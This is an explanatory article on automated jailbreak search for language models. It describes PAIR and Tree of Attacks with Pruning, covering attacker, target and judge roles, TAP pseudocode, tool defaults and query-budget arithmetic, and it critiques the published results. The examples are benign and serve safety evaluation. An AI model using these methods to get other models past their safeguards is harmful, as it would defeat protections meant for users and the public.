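# Tree search with pruning for automated jailbreak generation

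## How language models are used to find jailbreaks

Tree search with pruning is a family of methods for automatically testing the safety of language models. One model writes prompts intended to make another model break its rules, a program scores the responses, and the search continues from the prompts that came closest to succeeding. The methods date from late 2023 and extend a simpler procedure in which the attacking model repeatedly rewrites a single prompt.

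Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for instructions on injuring people or damaging property. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past this training. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter et al., 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as an interaction intended to make a model break its own rules. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis et al., 2023) also requires the response to supply what was requested, which matters for scoring. For example, if the forbidden request is how to cut down a stop sign, an explanation of how stop signs are made does not count as a jailbreak.

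Developers look for jailbreaks in their own models to learn how easily other people will find them. A report by the US standards agency NIST (2025) on attacks against AI systems recommends such evaluations to help decide how far to trust a model and what to let it do. People can search by hand. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, OpenAI employed experts from many fields to write prompts that exposed the failures of early versions of GPT-4. That work is slow, and someone has to repeat it whenever the model changes. Developers can rerun an automated search overnight and use the prompts it finds for further safety training. The search also gives them a rough idea of what an outsider with no special knowledge could achieve with the same software. However, NIST warns that current evaluations may miss weaknesses that people with more time, money or luck could exploit, and that a result describes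 a model at one moment.

### Access, roles and measures

With black-box access, a tester can send prompts to a model and read its responses, but can't see its weights, its gradients or the probabilities of words it might have produced instead. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) call this sampling access in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, and any paying customer of a commercial model has it. White-box methods need the weights. Chao and colleagues compared their method with one of these, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which optimises a string of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and attaches it to the request. The resulting strings usually look like gibberish, and in the first version of the paper GCG used 256,000 queries for each request. Mehrotra and colleagues argue that black-box attacks in ordinary language deserve more concern,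 because they work even when a company keeps the details of its model secret and tend to get past filters that look for improbable text.

Three programs take part in the search. The *target* is the model whose refusals the tester wants to check. The *attacker* is a language model that writes and rewrites the candidate prompts. The *judge*, usually also a language model, scores how fully the target's response meets the forbidden request, which goes by the name of the *goal*. In the notation of Chao and colleagues, the problem is to

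$$\text{find } P \text{ such that } \mathrm{JUDGE}(P,R)=1, \quad \text{where } R \sim q_T(P).$$

Here P is a prompt and R is the target T's response to it, drawn from the distribution q_T(P). Because R is random, the same prompt may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Testers often set the target's sampling temperature to zero to make its responses close to deterministic.

The hardest part of applying the formula is choosing the JUDGE function. Chao and colleagues at first used GPT-4, which rated each response from 1 to 10, and they counted only a 10 as a success. Their revised paper of July 2024 compares six judges, including Llama Guard, a model built to classify text as safe or unsafe, and a list of stock refusal phrases. Checking a response against the list takes very little computation, but it counts an irrelevant answer as a success if the answer contains none of the phrases.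 Success rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of goals for which the search finds a successful prompt. Efficiency is usually measured by the number of target queries, where one query is one prompt sent to the target and one response received. Queries cost money and take time. NIST also lists a cap on the number of queries per user among the possible defences, so an attack that needs fewer queries is harder to stop. Because almost any search will find more jailbreaks if it runs longer, ASR@B combines the two measures as the share of goals for which the search succeeds within B target queries.

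### PAIR

Chao and colleagues introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), the standard form of linear refinement, in which a loop rewrites one prompt at a time without branching.

1. The attacker receives the goal and the record of the conversation so far, which holds its earlier prompts, the target's responses and the judge's scores. It writes a short note on what to improve and then one new prompt.
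2. The target receives the new prompt and answers it.
3. The judge scores the prompt and the response together.
4. If the score counts as a success, the program returns the prompt and stops. If not, it adds the prompt, the response and the score to the record and starts the next round, up to a maximum of K rounds.

The attacker model receives the whole history, while the target model receives each prompt at the start of a new conversation, so an early refusal can't make the target more likely to refuse later prompts.

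In a harmless example, an operator has told the target not to reveal how a novel ends. The target refuses the attacker's first prompt outright, and the judge gives the attempt a 1. The attacker notes what seems to have triggered the refusal and writes a second prompt. This time the target discusses the novel's themes but leaves out the ending, which might earn a 4. The third prompt builds on that partial answer. If it has drifted into asking about a different book, PAIR sends it anyway, and the drift becomes apparent only afterward.

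With PaLM-2, a Google model of the time, as the target, PAIR succeeded on 72% of goals with the written note and 56% without it. The attacker's instructions also contain worked examples. Removing them lowered the success rate by only two percentage points, but raised the average number of queries in a successful run from 14.6 to 21.3. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, did better as the attacker than the more capable GPT-3.5, succeeding on 72% of goals compared with 58%. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's own safety training is one of the reasons. All of these comparisons use the same 50 goals, so removing the note made a difference of eight goals and removing the examples made a difference of one.

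PAIR runs N conversations in parallel, called streams, each with its own record and a limit of K rounds, so it sends the target at most N × K queries per goal. With a fixed query budget, the tester has to choose between more streams and longer ones. A few long streams might suit a goal that can be reached only through many small improvements, while many short streams try a wider variety of openings. Chao and colleagues clearly favor short streams. Their first version used 20 streams of three rounds, for a maximum of 60 queries, and the 2024 revision uses 30 streams of three rounds, for a maximum of 90. Mehrotra and colleagues restate the advice as a general rule that the budget should be divided among many copies of PAIR, with about three queries for each.

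In the first version of their paper, Chao and colleagues tested how the length of a conversation affects jailbreaking. They ran Vicuna against GPT-3.5 on thirty goals, in conversations of up to eight rounds, and recorded the round in which each jailbreak appeared. Most appeared on the first or second query, and further rounds added fewer and fewer. The revision extended the limit to twelve rounds and found the same pattern. Performance fell beyond fifty rounds, possibly because the attacker got stuck repeating itself.

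This supports short streams for that attacker and target, but it is weaker evidence about refinement in general. A stream stops when it succeeds, so the streams that reach round six have already failed five times and contain more than their share of hard goals and bad openings. Success would therefore decline somewhat in later rounds even if the attacker's rewriting were as good as ever. The repetition beyond fifty rounds also looks like a limit of a small 2023 model working from a very long transcript, and a stronger attacker might benefit more from longer streams. The early successes suggest that feedback may contribute less to methods of this kind than it appears to. If the first prompt in a stream often works, then part of PAIR's success comes from making many attempts, and only the rest comes from feedback.

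In its first published version, PAIR found jailbreaks for all 50 goals on Vicuna, 62% on GPT-4, 60% on GPT-3.5, 10% on Llama-2 and 6% on each of two early Claude models. Newer models have long since replaced all of these, so the rates are now of historical interest. PAIR is still notable for needing only a few dozen queries where GCG needed hundreds of thousands. Its published query averages can mislead, however, because they cover only successful runs. For GPT-4 the average is 16.6, but each goal on which PAIR failed used the full 60 queries. The average over all goals was therefore about 0.62 × 16.6 + 0.38 × 60, or roughly 33 queries, twice the published number. Mehrotra and colleagues average over all goals, so their query counts are not directly comparable with those in the PAIR paper.

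### Beam search and Tree of Thoughts

PAIR's streams don't share information. A stream whose last prompt scored 8 gets as many further queries as one whose last prompt scored 1, and PAIR rewrites the higher-scoring prompt only once. Computer scientists had methods for focusing effort on the better candidates long before language models existed.

Beam search is one of the oldest methods of tree search with pruning, and speech recognition systems used it in the 1970s. In each round, the program generates several successors from every candidate it holds, ranks them all together, and keeps only the best b, where b is the width of the beam. At a width of one, the method becomes hill climbing, which follows the single best option at every step. A beam search can miss a solution because the program may discard the candidate that would have led to it. Pryzant and colleagues applied beam search to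 whole prompts for classification tasks. A model criticises each prompt based on the errors it produced and rewrites it in several ways, and the program carries the best four prompts forward. They compared this with a greedy search that follows one line and a flat search that generates all its candidates at once, with the same limit on queries for all three. On spotting jailbreak attempts in users' messages, the beam reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 0.85, against 0.82 for the greedy search and 0.80 for the flat one. It scored 0.67 on detecting false statements, against 0.63 for both rivals, and 0.88 on detecting sarcasm, against 0.85 and 0.87. These leads are small and rest on three trials with 150 test examples per task, so they are only weak evidence in favour of branching.

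*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) brought the same kind of search to reasoning. A language model builds a solution in steps, and the designer chooses what counts as a step, how the model proposes steps, how it evaluates an unfinished solution, and which search algorithm decides where to continue. One version keeps the b most promising states at each level, which is essentially a beam search. The clearest test is the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, a first step might be 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. At each step GPT-4 proposed continuations and labelled each one "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 solved 4% when it wrote out its reasoning in a single pass, 45% when the search kept one state at each level, and 74% when it kept five.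 When GPT-4 could instead revise a wrong answer up to ten times, it solved 27%, even though it was told whether each answer was right. About 60% of the single-pass attempts had already gone wrong at the first step, so a method that can drop a bad first step early has an advantage.

Those numbers may not carry over to jailbreak search, where PAIR corresponds to the revision loop. Mehrotra and colleagues, who designed Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the standard tree search method, hold that Tree of Thoughts is "not directly applicable" because writing a jailbreak does not break down into individual steps. In Tree of Thoughts, each node contains part of a solution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 guide, still defines the method this way, with a value for each node that estimates how promising the unfinished solution is. Each node in a jailbreak search contains a complete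 prompt, and branching rewrites the whole prompt. This makes jailbreak search closer to the prompt search of Pryzant and colleagues, although Mehrotra and colleagues do describe TAP's branching and pruning as an adapted form of Tree of Thoughts.

The difference also affects how useful scores are for pruning. In the Game of 24, if 24 cannot be reached from a state, nothing the model does next will change that, so pruning the state loses nothing. But a jailbreak prompt that scores 1 could still be one rewrite away from success, and one that scores 8 could be the best that its approach can produce. Keeping the high-scoring prompts helps only if their rewrites succeed more often than rewrites of the pruned prompts would.

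## The Tree of Attacks with Pruning algorithm, step by step

TAP runs PAIR's rewriting loop on several prompts at once and uses the judge's scores to choose which to rewrite next. Mehrotra and colleagues released it in December 2023 and presented it a year later at the NeurIPS machine learning conference. TAP adds an off-topic test to PAIR's attacker, target and judge. Before prompts are sent to the target, this test discards any that no longer ask for the goal. TAP's designers say it takes only a few more lines of code than PAIR.

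Three parameters limit the size of the search. The branching factor b is the number of rewrites the attacker makes from each prompt. The width w is the maximum number of prompts the program keeps for the next round, and the depth d is the maximum number of rounds. In the original experiments, b was 4, and w and d were both 10. These settings allow up to 400 target queries per goal, but the average search used fewer than 30 on most targets.

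### One round of the search

The search starts from a single node, the root, which holds the goal and an empty history. In outline, the program does the following:

```
create the root: the goal and an empty history
repeat for at most d rounds:
    for each node kept from the round before:
        do b times:
            the attacker takes the node's history and writes a new prompt
            create a child with that prompt and a copy of the history
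    discard every child whose prompt no longer asks for the goal
    for each child that remains:
        send its prompt to the target in a new conversation
        have the judge score the response from 1 to 10
        if the score is 10, return the prompt and stop
        add the prompt, response and score to the child's history
    keep the w children with the highest scores and discard the rest
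report that the search found no jailbreak
```

As in PAIR, the attacker writes a short note on what to change and then the prompt itself. It uses the same history for all b rewrites, so they differ only because its sampling is random. At the default settings, the first round produces four candidates and score pruning keeps up to ten, so it has nothing to discard until the second round, which can produce sixteen.

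Only the newest prompts compete for the w places, so the best score can fall from one round to the next. If a prompt scores 7 and all of its rewrites score 3, the search continues only from those rewrites that rank in the top w. It never returns to the prompt that scored 7, which remains only in the rewrites' histories. When several prompts tie for the last place, the pseudocode allows an arbitrary choice. Ties are likely in early rounds because every outright refusal should score 1.

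The published pseudocode has no rule for a round in which every candidate is off topic. PandaGuard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.attacks.tap*, a version of TAP written for a jailbreak benchmark, still keeps two candidates in that case and sends them to the target.

### What a node stores

Each node holds one prompt, its score and a history. The history lists every attempt on the path from the root to that node, with the target's response and the judge's score for each. Each child gets its own copy of the history, so later additions to one branch don't affect the others. PandaGuard makes this copy by duplicating the attacker's whole conversation every time it branches.

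Two nodes in the same round can therefore have completely separate histories if they descend from different first-round prompts. Mehrotra and colleagues designed it this way so that the search would follow separate lines of attack, with pruning to move effort toward the better ones. If all branches shared one history, an attacker revising a prompt built on approach X would also receive the refusals that approach Y had drawn, and might abandon X because of Y's failures.

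The drawback is that branches don't share information. If a certain word triggers refusals, the attacker has to discover this separately on each branch. PAIR's parallel streams have the same limitation. TAP compares scores across branches, but only to decide which branches continue.

As in PAIR, the target receives no history, so the program can send all of a round's prompts at once. But the attacker's history grows with depth. By the tenth round it contains nine earlier attempts, though the original experiments kept it manageable by limiting each response to 150 tokens. garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for weaknesses, has a setting for how much of the history to keep, which defaults to 1. If the attacker receives only the most recent attempt, a branch inherits little more than its parent's prompt and result, so keeping separate histories matters less.

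### The off-topic test and the judge

In the original experiments, GPT-4 tested prompts for relevance and scored responses, using different instructions for each task. The relevance test comes before the query. GPT-4 receives the goal and the candidate prompt and outputs yes or no, depending on whether the prompt is a request for the same information as the goal.

Mehrotra and colleagues illustrate the test with the goal of cutting down a stop sign. A prompt that asks how a criminal can cut down a stop sign is on topic, and one that asks how to fix a fallen stop sign is off topic. A well-trained target would probably refuse the first prompt because it is so blunt, but the prompt still passes because the test doesn't measure whether a prompt is likely to work. The paper's summary of the algorithm describes this step as eliminating the variations "unlikely to elicit undesirable information",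 which is accurate only in the narrow sense that an off-topic prompt will rarely elicit what the goal asks for.

Attack prompts often bury the request in a long story, so GPT-4's instructions are to ignore the story and consider only the request. If the test passes an off-topic prompt, the search wastes one query and perhaps a place in the next round. The worse error is rejecting a well-disguised prompt whose request does match the goal, because the search then loses that prompt and everything the attacker might have built on it. The most heavily disguised prompts seem the most likely to be wrongly rejected, and some of them may also be the most likely to get past the target.

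After the query, the judge receives the goal, the prompt and the target's response. It uses the same instructions as in PAIR. A refusal or an irrelevant answer should score 1, and only a response that fully meets the goal should score 10.

A score of 10 ends the search, while lower scores determine which prompts the algorithm keeps. If the judge gives 10s too easily, the search stops before finding a real jailbreak. If its lower scores are unreliable, the search continues but uses queries on the wrong branches. garak's documentation warns that the judge model "needs to be particularly good". A safety-trained judge may also refuse to assess harmful text, just as a safety-trained attacker may refuse to write it.

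The off-topic test is useful even though the judge gives irrelevant answers the lowest score. It removes off-topic prompts before the program uses queries on them. It also separates them from on-topic prompts that the target refused, which the judge's score can't do because both get a 1. Without the test, in a round where most scores are 1, arbitrary tie-breaking could fill the next round with off-topic prompts.

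### A small search worked through

This example again uses a target whose operator has told it not to reveal how a novel ends. The goal is to get the ending. The branching factor is 2, the width is 2 and the limit is three rounds. The letters stand for prompts: A1 and A2 are rewrites of A, B11 and B12 are rewrites of B1, and so on. The scores are invented.

| Round | Candidates and scores | Kept | Attacker calls | Off-topic checks | Target queries | Judge scores |
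|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 1; B: 3 | A, B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | A1: 2; A2: off topic; B1: 6; B2: 4 | B1, B2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | B11: 5; B12: off topic; B21: 10; B22: 3 | B21 succeeds | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 |

In the first round, the target refuses A outright and answers B with remarks about the novel's themes. The program keeps both prompts because it has room for two. In the second round, A2 is about a different novel, so the program discards it before sending the other three candidates to the target. B1 and B2 score highest, so the program drops A1, which ends the line that began with A.

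The successful prompt in the third round, B21, is a rewrite of B2, which scored lower than B1. With a width of 1, the program would have kept only B1 and would not have generated B21. When the attacker wrote B21, its history contained the attempts with B and B2, but not the one with B1.

The table assumes that the program sends each round's prompts together. If it sent them one at a time, as the pseudocode does, it would stop at B21 without sending B22 and make seven target queries in total. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that running a round in parallel makes TAP faster. It also adds a few extra queries in the round that succeeds.

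Eight target queries took 36 model calls in all. PAIR makes one attacker call and one judge call in addition to each target query, so eight queries would take 24 calls. The difference grows with the share of candidates that the off-topic test removes. If it removes half, every target query requires two attacker calls, two off-topic checks and one judge score. The extra calls are worthwhile when the target is expensive or limits queries per user. But a tester who pays for GPT-4 as the evaluator and has a cheap target may spend more on avoiding queries than the queries would have cost. Published query counts for TAP usually include only calls to the target. *Fair ASR* (2026), a comparison of black-box attacks, plots attacker calls and target calls on separate axes to show this tradeoff.

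In practice, a search can also need more attacker calls than candidates, because the attacker has to return its note and prompt in a fixed format and weaker models sometimes fail to do so. garak allows five attempts by default. PandaGuard allows 43,200 and pauses for one second after each failure, so a persistent formatting error could delay a single prompt for at least twelve hours.

### PAIR as a special case of TAP

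With a branching factor of 1, each prompt has at most one child, so the tree is a chain. Score pruning then has no effect at any width, because there is never more than one prompt to rank. If the tester also turns off the off-topic test, the chain is a single stream of PAIR, the method of Chao and colleagues. In its recommended form, PAIR runs many short streams independently.

garak relies on this relationship. Its documentation calls TAP "a generalised form of PAIR", and its PAIR test runs on the TAP code. However, the documentation lists the same defaults for the two tests apart from the number of streams, including a branching factor of 4 with pruning on. Anyone who wants PAIR in the strict sense should check what the program actually does with those settings.

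### TAP as beam search with a filter

Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, describe TAP as beam search over prompts. Let S_t be the set of prompts kept after round t. For a prompt p, let h(p) be its history and A_b(h(p)) the b rewrites that the attacker produces from it. Let O(p′) equal 1 if a candidate p′ is on topic and 0 if it isn't, and let r(p′) be the judge's score for the target's response to p′. With slight changes to their notation, one round is

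$$C_{t+1} = \bigcup_{p \in S_t} A_b(h(p)), \qquad V_{t+1} = \{p' \in C_{t+1} : O(p') = 1\}, \qquad S_{t+1} = \mathrm{Top}_w(V_{t+1};\, r).$$

The program expands every prompt it holds, filters the results, and keeps the w prompts with the highest scores. Pryzant and colleagues used the same procedure, without the filter, to improve classification prompts. The filter is useful in TAP because scoring a candidate requires querying the target, and the off-topic test can reject some candidates without a query.

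TAP scores candidates differently from the beam search used in speech recognition. A speech recogniser multiplies the probabilities of all the words so far, so a candidate's score reflects its whole path. In TAP, the score depends only on the response to the latest prompt. A prompt that has improved from 1 to 3 to 5 ranks level with one that has slipped from 8 to 5, although the improving line may well be more promising. The attacker's histories contain both trajectories, so it can take them into account when it rewrites prompts, but the selection step uses only the latest scores.

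### Settings in later versions

TAP searches vary widely in size. PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit for this kind of testing, has much smaller defaults than the original and lets users turn off the off-topic test. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), the attacker writes seven opening prompts, and the search keeps only two from then on.

| Version | Branching factor | Width | Depth |
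|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrotra and colleagues | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| garak | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Morasso and colleagues | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| PandaGuard | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| PyRIT | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* | 3, after 7 opening prompts | 2 | 4 |

PandaGuard's version also changes the selection step. After the off-topic test, it cuts the candidates down to the width before it queries the target. At a width of 10, it therefore sends at most ten prompts per round, while the original pseudocode with the same branching factor could send a hundred. The prompts have no scores at that point, so the cut can't favor the better ones. The judge then scores at most ten prompts, and the search keeps them all because they fit within the width. The scores still reach the attacker as feedback and can still end the search, but they no longer determine which prompts it keeps.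 Results from this version therefore provide little evidence about whether selecting prompts by score helps.

### Why parallel streams repeat each other

Mehrotra and colleagues give two reasons for adding branching and pruning to PAIR, both from watching it run. The first is redundancy. PAIR's designers recommend many short streams, presumably to get varied prompts, but Mehrotra and colleagues found that many of the first prompts followed nearly identical strategies. They suspect this happens because every stream starts from the same empty history. With 20 streams of three rounds, a third of PAIR's 60 possible prompts come from that starting point. At its default settings, TAP generates only four prompts from the empty history and at most four from any later history.

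The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The paper doesn't measure how similar the prompts were, and says only that less repetition in the histories "likely reduces" repetition in the prompts. The sampling settings may also have contributed. The paper reports that the attacker's top-p value was 0.1, so the model chose each token from only the most probable options, which together make up about 10% of the probability. If that number is right, prompts written from the same history would tend to resemble each other in any method, including the four siblings at each branch of TAP. One simpler remedy than a tree would be to give each PAIR stream different opening instructions.

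Pruning by score can also reduce variety in another way. Every prompt in the tree descends from one of the four first-round prompts, and once the last descendant of one of them is pruned, that family can't return. In the worked example, only B's family was left after two rounds. At the default settings, all ten surviving prompts could likewise descend from a single first-round prompt. PAIR's 20 streams may start out alike, but none can displace another. To address the narrowness of automated attacks, Morasso and colleagues run several TAP searches side by side, each with its own instructions and its own set of surviving prompts, so prompts from one search can't displace those from another.

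### Why prompts drift off topic

The other reason is that the attacker can drift off topic. Mehrotra and colleagues observed this in most of the prompts PAIR's attacker wrote. That attacker was the small Vicuna-13B, and a more capable model would probably drift less often. The off-topic test would then remove fewer prompts, and turning it off, as PyRIT allows, would matter less.

There is a reasonable argument for sending some off-topic prompts anyway. The attacker would then have its own failures in the history, with low scores attached, and might learn to stay with the goal. Mehrotra and colleagues consider this and report that the opposite happens. Writing P_i for the i-th prompt in a conversation and G for the goal, they found that

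$$\Pr[P_i \text{ off topic for } G \mid P_{i-1} \text{ off topic}] > \Pr[P_i \text{ off topic for } G \mid P_{i-1} \text{ on topic}].$$

They call the probability on the left "significantly higher (up to 50%)", but don't make clear whether 50% is the difference or the probability itself. Either way, they conclude that off-topic prompts in the history make further off-topic prompts more likely. TAP removes off-topic prompts before it records anything, so none appear in any later prompt's history.

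The inequality doesn't establish that conclusion, because some goals may be harder to stay on topic for than others. Suppose the attacker drifts on 80% of its prompts for half of the goals and on 20% for the other half, and earlier prompts have no influence on later ones. Half of all prompts are then off topic, and two consecutive prompts are both off topic with probability 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34. The chance of drift is therefore 0.34 / 0.5, or 68%, after an off-topic prompt and 0.16 / 0.5, or 32%, after an on-topic one. This gap of 36 percentage points appears even though earlier prompts have no effect.

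A direct test would hold the goal and the earlier history fixed, replace only the last prompt with an on-topic or an off-topic one, and compare what the attacker writes next. Mehrotra and colleagues don't report such a test. Their explanation may still be correct, since a small model could plausibly imitate its own recent prompts. Even if it's wrong, the off-topic check is useful because it saves a query each time it catches a prompt that has drifted from the goal. But if drift depends mainly on the goal, keeping off-topic prompts out of the history won't prevent it, and the attacker will keep producing prompts that the check has to discard on difficult goals.

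## What arithmetic says about query budgets

TAP's three settings determine the largest number of prompts it can send for one goal. In round t it rewrites at most min(b^(t−1), w) prompts, b times each, so over d rounds the limit is

$$Q_{\max} = \sum_{t=1}^{d} b \cdot \min(b^{\,t-1}, w).$$

With the defaults of b = 4, w = 10 and d = 10, the first round allows 4 queries, the second 16 and each of the other eight 40, for a total of 340. Mehrotra and colleagues get their limit of 400 from the simpler but looser bound w × b × d. They also give a round-by-round sum that comes to 380 because it has eleven terms instead of ten, although their description stops the search after d rounds.

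By the same calculation, PyRIT's defaults allow 24 queries. *Fair ASR* starts each tree from three roots and branches three ways, which allows 9 queries in the first round, 27 in the second and 30 in each later round. Its cap of 100 queries would therefore stop the search early in the fifth of ten rounds, unless the off-topic test had already removed many candidates.

Mehrotra and colleagues chose TAP's settings so that it would send about as many queries as PAIR. The two can match only on average, because PAIR was limited to 60 queries in their experiments and TAP can send 280 more than that on a difficult goal.

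### What goes into a mean number of queries

Let s be the share of goals on which a search succeeds, and let Q_S and Q_F be the average numbers of queries in successful and failed searches. The average over all goals is

$$\bar{Q} = s\,Q_S + (1-s)\,Q_F.$$

Only failed searches continue until they run out of rounds or prompts, so a method can lower its mean query count by succeeding on more goals, even if it doesn't succeed any sooner.

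*Fair ASR* counts every failure as the full 100 queries, so the mean can be split into queries from failed searches and queries from successful ones. Against Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeded on 91.5% of goals with a mean of 16.2 queries. Failures contributed 8.5 queries to that mean, and successful searches averaged about 8.4. Against gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, TAP succeeded on 22.5% of goals with a mean of 85.7 queries. Failures contributed 77.5, and successful searches averaged 36. Most of the gap between the two means comes from the number of failures.

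Mehrotra and colleagues counted the queries each search sent and didn't list failures separately, but their results still limit the possible values of Q_F. On Llama-2-7B, TAP succeeded on 4% of 50 goals with a mean of 66.4 queries, or 3,320 in total. The 48 failures therefore averaged between 55 queries, if the two successes took the full 340 each, and 69, if the successes took one each. When Llama Guard screened the same model's responses, TAP succeeded on no goals, so its mean of 60.3 queries is the average for a failed search. Failed searches against this model thus used, on average, about a fifth of the queries that the settings allow. On Claude 3 Opus, where TAP succeeded on 60% of goals with a mean of 116.2 queries, failures could have averaged as many as 289.

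The same arithmetic can be used to find means that don't fit their description. With Llama Guard in place, the paper reports that PAIR used a mean of 15.7 queries on Llama-2-7B, with 4% success. A failed PAIR run should use all 60 queries, so the 96% of runs that failed would alone bring the mean to 57.6. Either the reported mean leaves out the failures or the runs stopped early. Either way, it is poor evidence that PAIR needs fewer queries than TAP against protected models.

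### Why failed searches end early

In the published pseudocode, a search can end early if the off-topic test removes every candidate in a round, because none are left to rewrite.

A simple model of how often this should happen assumes that each candidate is off topic with probability q, independently of the others, and that the test makes no mistakes. Each prompt then leaves b(1 − q) usable rewrites on average, where b is the branching factor. If that number is below 1, the tree tends to shrink from round to round. This happens when more than 75% of candidates are off topic for b = 4, or more than 50% for b = 2. The table applies the model to b = 4, ignoring the width limit, and none of its values come from an experiment.

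| Off-topic share | Usable rewrites per prompt | Search dies in round 1 | Search dies by round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 6% | 9% |
| 70% | 1.2 | 24% | 57% |
| 80% | 0.8 | 41% | 96% |

Without branching, a single off-topic prompt ends the search. If half of all prompts are off topic, only one chain in 1,024 lasts ten rounds.

In this model, failed searches of about 60 queries correspond to an off-topic share between 60% and 70%, which fits Mehrotra and colleagues' observation that most of the attacker's prompts were off topic. But another of their results suggests that something else also cut searches short. They ran TAP against GPT-4 Turbo without the off-topic test, and it succeeded on 72% of goals with a mean of 55.4 queries. With no test to remove candidates, each of the 14 failures should have used all 340 queries, which would have put the mean above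 95. Instead, the failures can't have averaged more than 195 queries. The attacker may have failed to return usable prompts, or some runs may have had smaller limits than the paper states. So we shouldn't attribute the whole difference between 340 and 60 to the off-topic test.

A search that fails early also leaves most of its query budget unused. A tester who allows 340 queries per goal could start another tree from scratch, and could run about five trees in total if each failure used 60 queries.

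### What the off-topic test saves and loses

The test can also reject on-topic candidates. Let r be the share of these that it wrongly rejects, and suppose it catches every off-topic one. With q = 50% and r = 10%, the program sends 45 of 100 candidates. It saves 50 useless queries and loses 5 prompts that might have worked.

If on-topic prompts succeed with probability p, each query succeeds with probability (1 − q)p without the test and p with it. In this example, the test doubles the yield of each query, and r doesn't affect that result at all. Wrong rejections cost attacker calls instead, because the attacker has to write 1/(1 − r) times as many candidates to get the same number through. If the test also lets through a share u of the off-topic prompts, the chance of success per query becomes

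$$p \cdot \frac{(1-q)(1-r)}{(1-q)(1-r)+qu}.$$

With u = 20%, that is 0.82p, which is still well above the 0.5p without a test.

The calculation changes if the test tends to reject the best prompts. Suppose that a tenth of on-topic prompts are so well disguised that they succeed 20% of the time, while the rest succeed 2% of the time. The average success rate for on-topic prompts is 3.8%. Without the test, half of the queries are wasted on off-topic prompts, so the average success rate per query is 1.9%. If the test rejects exactly the well-disguised tenth, the rate is 2.0%. The test loses nearly all of its benefit even though it is wrong about only one on-topic prompt in ten, so its overall accuracy matters less than which prompts it gets wrong.

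Wrong rejections also make a tree more likely to run out of prompts. The average number of usable rewrites per prompt is b(1 − q)(1 − r). At b = 4 and q = 70%, this is 1.2 if the test makes no wrong rejections (r = 0). At r = 20% it falls to 0.96, so the tree shrinks on average.

### Independent attempts

The simplest alternative to a tree is best-of-N sampling, which sends many random variations of a prompt and counts a success if any one works. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N is

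$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

At p = 5%, this rises from 5% for one attempt to 40% for ten and 95% for sixty. Real curves are flatter, for two reasons that the next table illustrates with invented rates. In all four cases, a single attempt succeeds on 5% of goals on average. In the "mixed goals" columns, the success rate is 18% for a quarter of goals, 2% for another quarter, and 0% for the remaining half. In the "groups of five" columns, attempts come in sets that share a strategy and succeed or fail together.

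| Attempts | Same rate, independent | Mixed goals, independent | Same rate, groups of five | Mixed goals, groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 26% | 10% | 9% |
| 60 | 95% | 43% | 46% | 28% |
| 100 | 99% | 47% | 64% | 33% |

When goals vary in difficulty, later attempts go mostly to the hard ones, as in PAIR's later rounds. After ten failures on a randomly chosen goal, the next independent attempt has only a 1.4% chance of succeeding. If attempts come in groups of five that succeed or fail together, sixty attempts are no more likely to produce a success than twelve independent ones. PAIR's near-identical opening prompts would have this effect.

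Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, work out the curve for goals of varying difficulty. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β. Averaging (1 − p)^N over it gives the share of goals that still resist after N attempts:

$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

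Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N, failures decline as a power of N, which is much slower than the exponential decline for a fixed p. At a fixed p of 5%, every 13 or 14 further attempts halve the remaining failures. At α = 0.4, each halving multiplies the total number of attempts needed by 5.7. The paper describes a small α as a sign that risk grows quickly with N, but its formula implies that risk grows slowly.

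Feng and colleagues tested the formula on 159 harmful goals, with three attacks, two targets and two judges. Using 100 attempts per goal, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each goal's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N, was off by 12 points. It treats a goal with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable, although later attempts break many such goals. To account for goals that really are unbreakable, they also give a version of the formula that levels off below 100%.

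*Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success doesn't follow a clean power law in N and attributes the eventual exponential decline in failures to the limited size of the datasets. This explanation is plausible because any finite set has a hardest breakable goal, and once only goals like that remain, failures fall at a fixed rate. Under either account, assuming a fixed p is too optimistic for a few hundred queries.

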